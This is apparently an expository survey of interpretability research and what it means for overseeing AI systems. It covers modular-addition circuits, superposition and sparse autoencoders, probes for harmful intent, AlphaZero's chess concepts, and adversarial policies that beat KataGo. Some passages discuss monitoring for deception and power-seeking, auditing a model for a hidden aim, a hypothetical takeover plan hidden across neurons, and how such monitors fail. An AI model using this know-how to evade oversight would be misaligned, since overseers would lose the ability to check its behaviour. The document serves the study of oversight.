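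An overseer who watched only the test score would have seen no change for 8,000 passes and then a sudden new ability. The two measures would not have given much warning either, because the researchers could define them only after analyzing the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, such measures can typically be defined only after this kind of analysis. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the ability would appear.

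*Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises a later theory by Varma and colleagues (2023), which treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that gets the same results with smaller weights. The theory predicted that a network that had already generalised could go back to memorising if its training continued on too little data, and experiments confirmed this "ungrokking".

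### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the procedure described above the "clock" and concluded that a standard transformer used it. They also trained a version with constant attention, which passes on both numbers in the same way whatever their values. This removed the network's easiest way to multiply, but the network still reached 100% accuracy, using a procedure they called the "pizza".

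The pizza procedure also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a clock face, the pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and their midpoints all lie on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by finding which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Finding the midpoint takes only addition, and finding the slice takes little more than absolute values, which the network's neurons compute easily.

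The method has a weak spot. The numbers 9 and 3 also add up to 12, but they sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines meet. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 1 and 7 are there too, although these pairs have different sums. The weakness appears in the formula for an answer's score at frequency *k*:

- Clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)
- Pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

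The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. With an odd modulus such as 59, they can come close to being opposite but never are exactly. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right, compared with 91.4% with three.

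The pizza formula also fits the pizza network's scores better than the clock formula does. When the researchers isolated each of the network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

They then trained many networks between the two designs, varying the width and the amount of normal attention. The procedure switched quite sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, though some networks seemed to mix the two. Most networks fitted neither description neatly. Of the one-layer networks that answered every held-out pair correctly, only about 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. In networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged them along lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

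### One algorithm or several?

If small changes to a network's design lead to unrelated procedures, explaining one network is less likely to help us understand the next. A group based largely at McGill University argues in two papers that the procedures are related.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. They argue that the networks do something similar but looser, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and only the right answer belongs to every group. In the modulo-7 example, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives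 them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

On this account, clock and pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, as two programmers can write the same search method with different data structures. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all followed this pattern closely.

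In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the clock and pizza networks differ in the way that Zhong and colleagues thought. They downloaded the original networks and found that the signals arriving at the neurons formed the same flat disc in both, the shape that results from averaging two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice." In a network that received its two numbers side by side, instead of added together, the signals formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut). But the disc is a flattened torus, so they count both shapes as members of one family.

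This is good evidence that the two networks begin their calculations in the same way. It doesn't fully settle the dispute, because Zhong and colleagues based much of their distinction on the networks' final scores. They measured how much the score for the correct answer varied with the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (strong dependence) to 1 (none). The pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that activity inside the clock network depends on distance too. Two networks can share a first step and an overall strategy but differ in between, so the disagreement is partly about how much detail to consider when deciding whether two algorithms are different.

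Another open question is why training produces waves at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how two-layer networks come to hold something like a majority vote among frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and tries instead to derive the waves from statistical regularities in the training pairs. McCracken and colleagues report that the number of frequencies in a simple one-layer network is about half the modulus, but that adding a second layer or a trainable input table cuts this to a handful. They don't know why.

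On a related task, an explanation that looked well supported was later overturned. One team extended the clock idea to permutations, the ways of reordering a list, and proposed a single method for all such problems. According to McCracken and colleagues, another team then analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found that the networks used a different method.

### What a perfect score leaves open

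*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that testing alone cannot show that a widely used system is safe. Grokking is a simple example of the first point. Nanda and colleagues' network had a perfect training score both when it had memorised the training pairs and when it could add, and only its score on the test pairs differed.

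Testing cannot distinguish the clock network from the pizza network, because both get every pair right. This doesn't matter for modular addition, where anyone can try all the inputs. Nobody can try every input to a language model, so two models with the same test results might still differ on an untested input.

Knowing the procedure can show where to look for such a difference. If the pizza explanation is right, a network left with one circle should fail on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on it, while a clock network should not. When Zhong and colleagues reduced both networks to one circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. Both networks had originally scored 100%, so no one could have predicted this difference from their scores.

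## Networks that store more concepts than they have neurons

Nanda and colleagues could say what most neurons did in their network for modular addition. Oversight would be much easier if networks for photographs and text were organised the same way, with one neuron for dog snouts and another for the colour red. People could then see what a network was representing by checking which neurons were active.

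Some neurons, such as the curve detectors in image networks, respond to one kind of thing. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. InceptionV1, an image network, has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees a polysemantic neuron active can't tell from that neuron alone which of several things it is responding to.

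### Concepts as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation in which each concept, or feature, is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has two neurons, their activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a feature can correspond to any direction on that plane, not only to the two axes.

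To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. If the directions have length 1, reading along one direction while a different feature is present gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0 when the directions are at right angles, so neither feature changes the reading of the other. But a plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other, and a layer of 512 neurons can hold only 512. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A large layer has room for many directions that overlap only slightly, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

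Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce this arrangement. They trained a toy network to compress a long list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original list.

1. The input **x** is a list of features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
2. The network computes **h** = *W***x**, a shorter list. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature.
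3. It reads the features back as **x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**). *W*ᵀ reads along the same directions, **b** is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. The loss is the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all features, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

In one experiment, a network was trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposites. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

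### The pentagon

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). The table gives the readings before and after ReLU when each direction has length 1 and each feature that is present has the value 1.

| Feature | Only 1 present | After ReLU | 1 and 3 present | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
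| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the readings are nearly right. ReLU removes the two negative errors, and the two false readings of 0.31 are much weaker than the true one. A negative constant in **b** can remove those as well. For example, if the directions are 1.2 long and the constant is −0.45, the reading for feature 1 is 0.99 and every other reading is zero. However, the constant also shrinks weak signals, so a feature with value 0.5 now has a reading of 0.27. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had a slight negative constant, with the lengths adjusted to compensate.

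With features 1 and 3 present together, the result is badly wrong. The strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent.

### Why training produces the overlap

Elhage and colleagues split the loss into a part from leaving features out and a part from interference between the features that the network keeps. The pentagon shows how the two compare. Suppose all features are equally important, only one is present at a time, its value is 1, and **b** is zero. If the network keeps two features and drops three, each dropped feature adds 1 to the loss, for a total of 3. The pentagon keeps all five, but each feature causes four false readings. Without ReLU, the squares of these readings add up to 1.5 per feature, or 7.5 in total, so dropping three features is better. With ReLU, only the two readings of 0.31 remain for each feature, and the total falls to 0.95, much less than the loss from dropping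 three.

That calculation assumes that features occur one at a time, which is closer to true when they are rare. If each of the five is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 2% of inputs contain two or more. If each is present in half of inputs, 81% do.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates when two features should share a single number. Each feature is present with probability *p*. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an average squared error of *p*. Storing one as +1 and the other as −1 fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and the network misses both, which gives an average squared error of 2*p*². At *p* = 5%, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Sharing gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half.

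The loss measures only how accurately the network reconstructs the features, and gradient descent produces the overlap because it lowers that error. Something similar could happen in pretraining. To take an example from Elhage and colleagues, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, but a network that represents him can predict some passages better. There are a huge number of such rare features, and representing each one would lower the loss a little.

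Training also affects which features share space. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that occurred together were at right angles if there was room. If language models do the same, Korean text and HTTP requests could plausibly share a neuron, since few passages contain both.

Still, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but in which several features ended up on the same neuron because of the random starting weights.

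Bricken and colleagues found another reason neurons take on several meanings when they tried building networks without overlap. Suppose a network has one on/off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts the next word perfectly after A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions even though no directions overlap.

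### Undoing the packing

If a network does store its features in overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover them. They see only the activations, and have to work out both the directions and how strongly each feature is present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. For a list of activations **x**, it computes:

- strengths: *f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · (**x** − **b**) + *c*ᵢ)
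- reconstruction: **x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …
- loss: ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length 1 that is supposed to match one feature, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input. Training sets the directions, the weights **e**ᵢ that detect them, and the constants **b** and *c*ᵢ. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and each learned unit a latent. A latent is a candidate feature and may not match anything the network uses.

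The squared difference in the loss penalises poor reconstruction. On its own it would not identify the features, because with more directions than neurons there are many ways to reconstruct the same activations. The last term penalises every active latent, which favours reconstructions that use only a few. A larger constant λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

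In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is present, a dictionary with all five directions can reconstruct the activations as 1 × **d**₁, with a penalty of 1λ. It can reconstruct them equally well from the two neighbours, as 1.62 × **d**₂ + 1.62 × **d**₅, but with a penalty of 3.24λ. The penalty therefore favours the first reconstruction, which correctly uses only feature 1.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. They had tried more powerful methods, but worried that these might find features that the transformer itself couldn't access. To interpret a latent, they looked at the texts that activated it and at how changing it affected the predicted words. They argued that the typical latent was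 easier to interpret than a neuron. But they found no satisfactory single measure of a dictionary's quality, because no one has a list of a language model's true features to check it against.

### Millions of latents, and what they left out

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They applied it to the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Shi and colleagues report that the Anthropic team trained dictionaries of three sizes, the largest with 33.5 million latents. Some latents responded to errors that make code insecure, and others to bias, flattery, deception or power-seeking. When the researchers held some of these latents at a chosen value, the model's output changed in the way the latents' labels suggested. The researchers selected successful examples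 and tuned the strength of the changes by hand, so the results do not show how reliably the latents would detect deception.

Each of the three dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues also expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features than they had found.

A bigger dictionary might seem the obvious remedy. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the error falls as dictionaries grow, and found that the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. They did not settle why. One possibility is that part of the activations has no sparse structure to find. In support of this, they found that larger dictionaries reduced the error only very slowly on random data. Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

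unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

The formula gives an unexplained share of about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained, although this figure extrapolates far beyond the measurements.

The unexplained share of the variation is also different from the unexplained share of the behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the direction with the most variation had no effect on the model's output, except at the first position in the text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

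### Latents that split, go silent or fit by chance

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent from a smaller dictionary with several narrower ones. If dictionaries recovered the network's own features, the larger one should instead keep the smaller one's latents and add more. The splitting may reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but the training objective can also cause it. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two features and showed that a dictionary with 1,000 random latents could get a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents.

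Latents can also fail to activate on inputs where they should, which researchers call absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active for words beginning with S, but not for "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the information about the first letter instead. Absorption happens because it lowers the penalty. Suppose "begins with S" and "the word *short*" are two directions at right angles, both with strength 1. With a latent for each, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activations at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The absorption rate in Chanin and colleagues' tests reached about 35% and rose with the size of the dictionary.

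This is a serious problem for monitoring, because someone who checked the examples that most strongly activate the S latent would see only words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect that it doesn't activate on some others.

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can also disagree. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one small dictionary had a close match in another that started from different random weights, and Gerasimov and colleagues report that the latents that reappear carry most of the useful information. But some training methods produce different latents each time.

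The most worrying results cast doubt on the tests used to evaluate autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions and trained autoencoders with the same number of latents. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only three of the directions, although another design recovered nearly all of them. They also trained autoencoders on real models with some of the weights frozen at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well descriptions predict when latents are active, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, so the test shows very little about whether training found the right directions. A stricter test by Makelov and colleagues, in which editing a few latents had to change a model's answer in a specified way, did distinguish frozen autoencoders from trained ones.

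People also readily find patterns that mean nothing. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, an early language model. They saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neuron-like coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes the disappointment that followed the early success. A latent that researchers had labelled "God" might also be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

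### Simple probes did better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested whether sparse autoencoders, though imperfect, could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. Linear probes worked better and took far less computation to train. To make a linear probe, a researcher collects examples with and without a property and fits one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

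Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that would favour dictionaries, such as scarce data, wrong labels, or a change in the kind of input. Probes built on latents did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers write that they had wanted the method to win and were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they compared it with a stronger method. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts, and simple supervised methods again detected them better than latents did.

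These are strong results against using sparse autoencoders to detect something that people can already name and collect examples of. They are weaker evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find things that nobody has thought to look for. A probe can't do that, because someone has to choose its target. Auditors have used a sparse autoencoder this way to search a language model for a hidden aim. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that the method is useful for other tasks, and still call it exciting. Shi and colleagues defend superposition, the theory behind the method, by pointing out that absorption can happen even when the features do not overlap at all. Absorption is a fault in the recovery method, so it does not count against the theory.

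Work on dictionaries has continued. The platform Neuronpedia (2026) hosts Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 3 models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists an October 2025 report on detecting personal data for the Japanese firm Rakuten with probes built on latents. The report suggests commercial interest, but a company's account of its own product is weak evidence that the method beats simpler ones.

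### Are the neurons readable after all?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders can. Researchers had trained sparse autoencoders partly because explanations in terms of neurons seemed to need too many of them. But a short list of neurons is only helpful if people can tell what each one does.

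Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main evidence for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now says that the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. He thinks that neurons often start with one concept and acquire related ones during training. A neuron in a language model might first respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

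His figures are striking. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With current AI tools, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. (A pole seems to be one side of a neuron's output, positive or negative.)

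The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects to reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the models are different. The 70% for GPT-2 XL is the closer comparison, but even that figure depends on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic and his definition is too loose. "Pointed things" is a reasonable description if it predicts new cases. Cammarata's neuron responded to pool tables and not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, which is some evidence for that description. But the BERT study is a reason to test such predictions on a large scale, since people found patterns in random directions as well.

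Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, superposition could still be common elsewhere in a network. The toy models show that training can produce it, but how much of it large networks contain is an open question. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating such a space and adjusting the surrounding weights would leave the model's computation unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. Being able to interpret the neurons in other parts of the network would not show how many features share that space.

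Nanda's other objection, that a correct account of a neuron's main function may still be incomplete, matters more for oversight. In his example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could, together with one that represents socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. Someone who examined either neuron alone would not see this. Accounts of dictionary latents can be incomplete in the same way, as the S latent that missed "short" shows.

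Researchers now use both approaches. On its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), Neuronpedia announced more sparse autoencoders in June and 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models in November.

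## Game programs trained only on wins and losses

Networks for photographs and text learn from things that people made, so it isn't very surprising when some of their features match human concepts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, allows a harder test because it learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained separate copies of it on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They gave each copy the rules and had it play against itself, with the result of each game as the only outside feedback.

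The chess copy then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The version of Stockfish from that time is much easier to read than AlphaZero's network. Its programmers wrote functions for material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety and other quantities, and the program multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Automatic tuning set some of these weights, but each one applies to a named quantity, unlike the weights in AlphaZero's network.

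### How a result changes the weights

For any position, the network outputs an estimate *v* of the final result and a probability *p* for each possible move. A separate search procedure uses both to look ahead. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it explores many continuations and arrives at revised probabilities, π, which favour the moves that turned out well in the search.
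2. The rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. For positions from the game, the training code calculates the loss (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the weights and *c* is a small constant.
4. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly to lower this loss, and the updated network plays the next games.

Suppose the network rated a position at 0.2, slightly favourable for the player to move, and that player went on to lose. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so the update lowers the estimate for that position. Suppose it also gave three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search revised these to 20%, 70% and 10%. The second term is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term is a form of weight decay, which also mattered in the modular addition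 experiments.

A game's result doesn't show which move lost it. Every position in which the loser was to move is labeled −1, even if the loser then played a brilliant move. These errors average out only over a huge number of positions. AlphaZero was trained with 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. The loss function has no term for king safety and doesn't reward the network for evaluating a position as a person would.

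### Looking for human concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the chess network anyway. Their main tool was the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations. Linear probes also did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts.

1. They defined each concept as a function that gives a number for any position. "Has both bishops", for example, is 1 or 0. Stockfish's own functions supplied many concepts, and the researchers wrote another 116.
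2. They drew 100,000 human games from a database, and computed the concepts and the network's activations for the positions in them.
3. For each concept, they trained a probe to predict its value from the 16,384 activations in one layer. A penalty on the probe's weights made it rely on few of these activations. The network itself stayed fixed.
4. They scored the probe on 30,000 positions that it had not trained on.
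5. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in training.

The score for most concepts was *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

A probe with thousands of inputs might succeed even if the network has learned nothing relevant. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. For many real concepts, probes on the raw board and the untrained network also scored low, so the later improvement must have come from training.

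The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation of a position reached an *r*² above 0.75 in the tenth layer. Its squared errors were therefore less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average. Other probes detected whether the player could capture the enemy queen, or whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. The network represents the opponent's threats, so it does some looking ahead itself instead of leaving it all to the search procedure.

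Probes did worse on some other concepts, many of which concerned pawns. The probes for threats did best in the early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may compute threats as an intermediate result and then discard them, or store them in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. Someone who looked only at the last layer could miss them.

### When the concepts appeared

For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million-step training run, then rose quickly. The researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate *v* from a few of Stockfish's concepts. Material began to help at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, mobility and threats began to help at 32,000 or later. In a separate test using only piece counts, the piece values approached those in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps.

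Before he saw the probe results, Kramnik reached similar conclusions by studying random samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the next version, at 64,000, was better at evaluating king safety. His agreement with the probes is useful evidence because he used a different method.

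In the modular addition study, researchers had to reverse-engineer the finished network before they could measure its progress. The chess probes didn't require this because people had defined the concepts beforehand. An overseer could in principle run similar probes during training, but only for concepts already defined.

A second training run produced much the same concepts at much the same times, but opening moves were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs put about 90% of their probability on the Berlin defence, while the other two put nearly as much on a more traditional reply. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good, so game results would do little to favour either one. The shared concepts fit Olah's observation that some features recur across networks, but the different replies show that networks with similar knowledge can choose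 different moves.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

A high probe score shows that information about a concept can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, or even that it represents that concept rather than another that usually occurs with it. A probe for "can capture the queen" might be detecting something closer to "can win a valuable piece". Distinguishing them would require test positions where the two differ. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation.

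The usual remedy is to change one thing and observe the effect. This is difficult in chess because the concepts depend on each other. If a queen stands between its king and an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. The researchers could instead edit the activations that the probe reads, but this might put the network in a state that no real position produces, which would make its output hard to interpret.

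A low score is also ambiguous, because a probe can miss information that the network has. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen with an activation at the queen's square. A probe limited to a few activations will use the squares where players capture queens most often and miss the rest, so it will score below 1.

The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In 12 of these it favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures because separate code plays them out. AlphaZero has no such code, and its network seems to have learned to account for them. These 12 errors therefore probably reflect a real difference between the programs rather than a failure of the probe.

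The researchers also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, without using labels, to look for concepts that were not on their list. Some of these patterns clearly showed possible moves, or the number of enemy pieces that could reach a square. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tested whether strong players could learn them. They also treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, but found the directions without human labels.

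1. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked highest in a position and compared it with lines that the search had ranked lower.
2. They looked for a direction along which the positions in the best line scored higher at every step, and favoured directions that used few activations. If two activations are 3 and 1 in the best line and 1 and 2 in a weaker one, for example, the direction has to rely on the first of them.
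3. They showed examples of each candidate concept to another AI program that didn't know it. They kept the concept only if the program then got better at playing such positions.
4. They discarded concepts that human games already seemed to contain. To judge this, they compared the activations that grandmasters' games produced in the network with those from AlphaZero's own games.

In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rook stand ready to attack the enemy king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

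Four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions, took part. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles over the three phases. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports how often they found AlphaZero's solution:

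| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but these percentages are based on very few puzzles. They are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before, and the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

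The study compares each player with their own earlier score, so some of the gain could also come from learning that these puzzles tend to be solved by strange moves whose benefits come later. An experiment in which other grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games could test this. The published version is suitably cautious in saying that the results "suggest an improvement". The players' comments, which Schut and colleagues take as a sign that the players understood AlphaZero's plans, give some further support.

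It is also debatable how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. Such combinations are still knowledge, and it is impressive that players at this level could learn them from a few examples. However, the players learned to recognise when a kind of plan works, but didn't get a definition they could check. The method also counted AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, so it could pass on AlphaZero's mistakes as easily as its insights.

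### The Go programs' hidden weakness

Some programs that play far better than any person make mistakes of this kind. One is KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against it at settings where it plays at a superhuman level.

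The adversaries beat KataGo by steering games into situations where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The strategy was simple enough for human experts to learn and use to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. It also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversaries had never trained against, so the cause can't be an accident in one network's weights.

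Players usually measure strength on the Elo scale, where a 97% win rate implies a lead of about 600 points. Judged only by its games against KataGo, the adversary would look far stronger, which is clearly wrong. A rating reduces results against many opponents to one number, and it predicts future results only if the next opponent resembles the earlier ones. KataGo's rating fairly summarized its results against opponents who tried to play good Go.

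Self-play probably has a similar limitation. The loss includes only positions that come up in training games, so if neither side ever tries a strategy, nothing corrects the network's response to it. Developers add randomness to reduce this problem. In the AlphaZero runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program chose its early moves partly by chance and mixed noise into its move probabilities. But random variation will rarely produce a long plan that looks bad until it works. Thompson's circuit failed in a similar way at temperatures that the search had never included.

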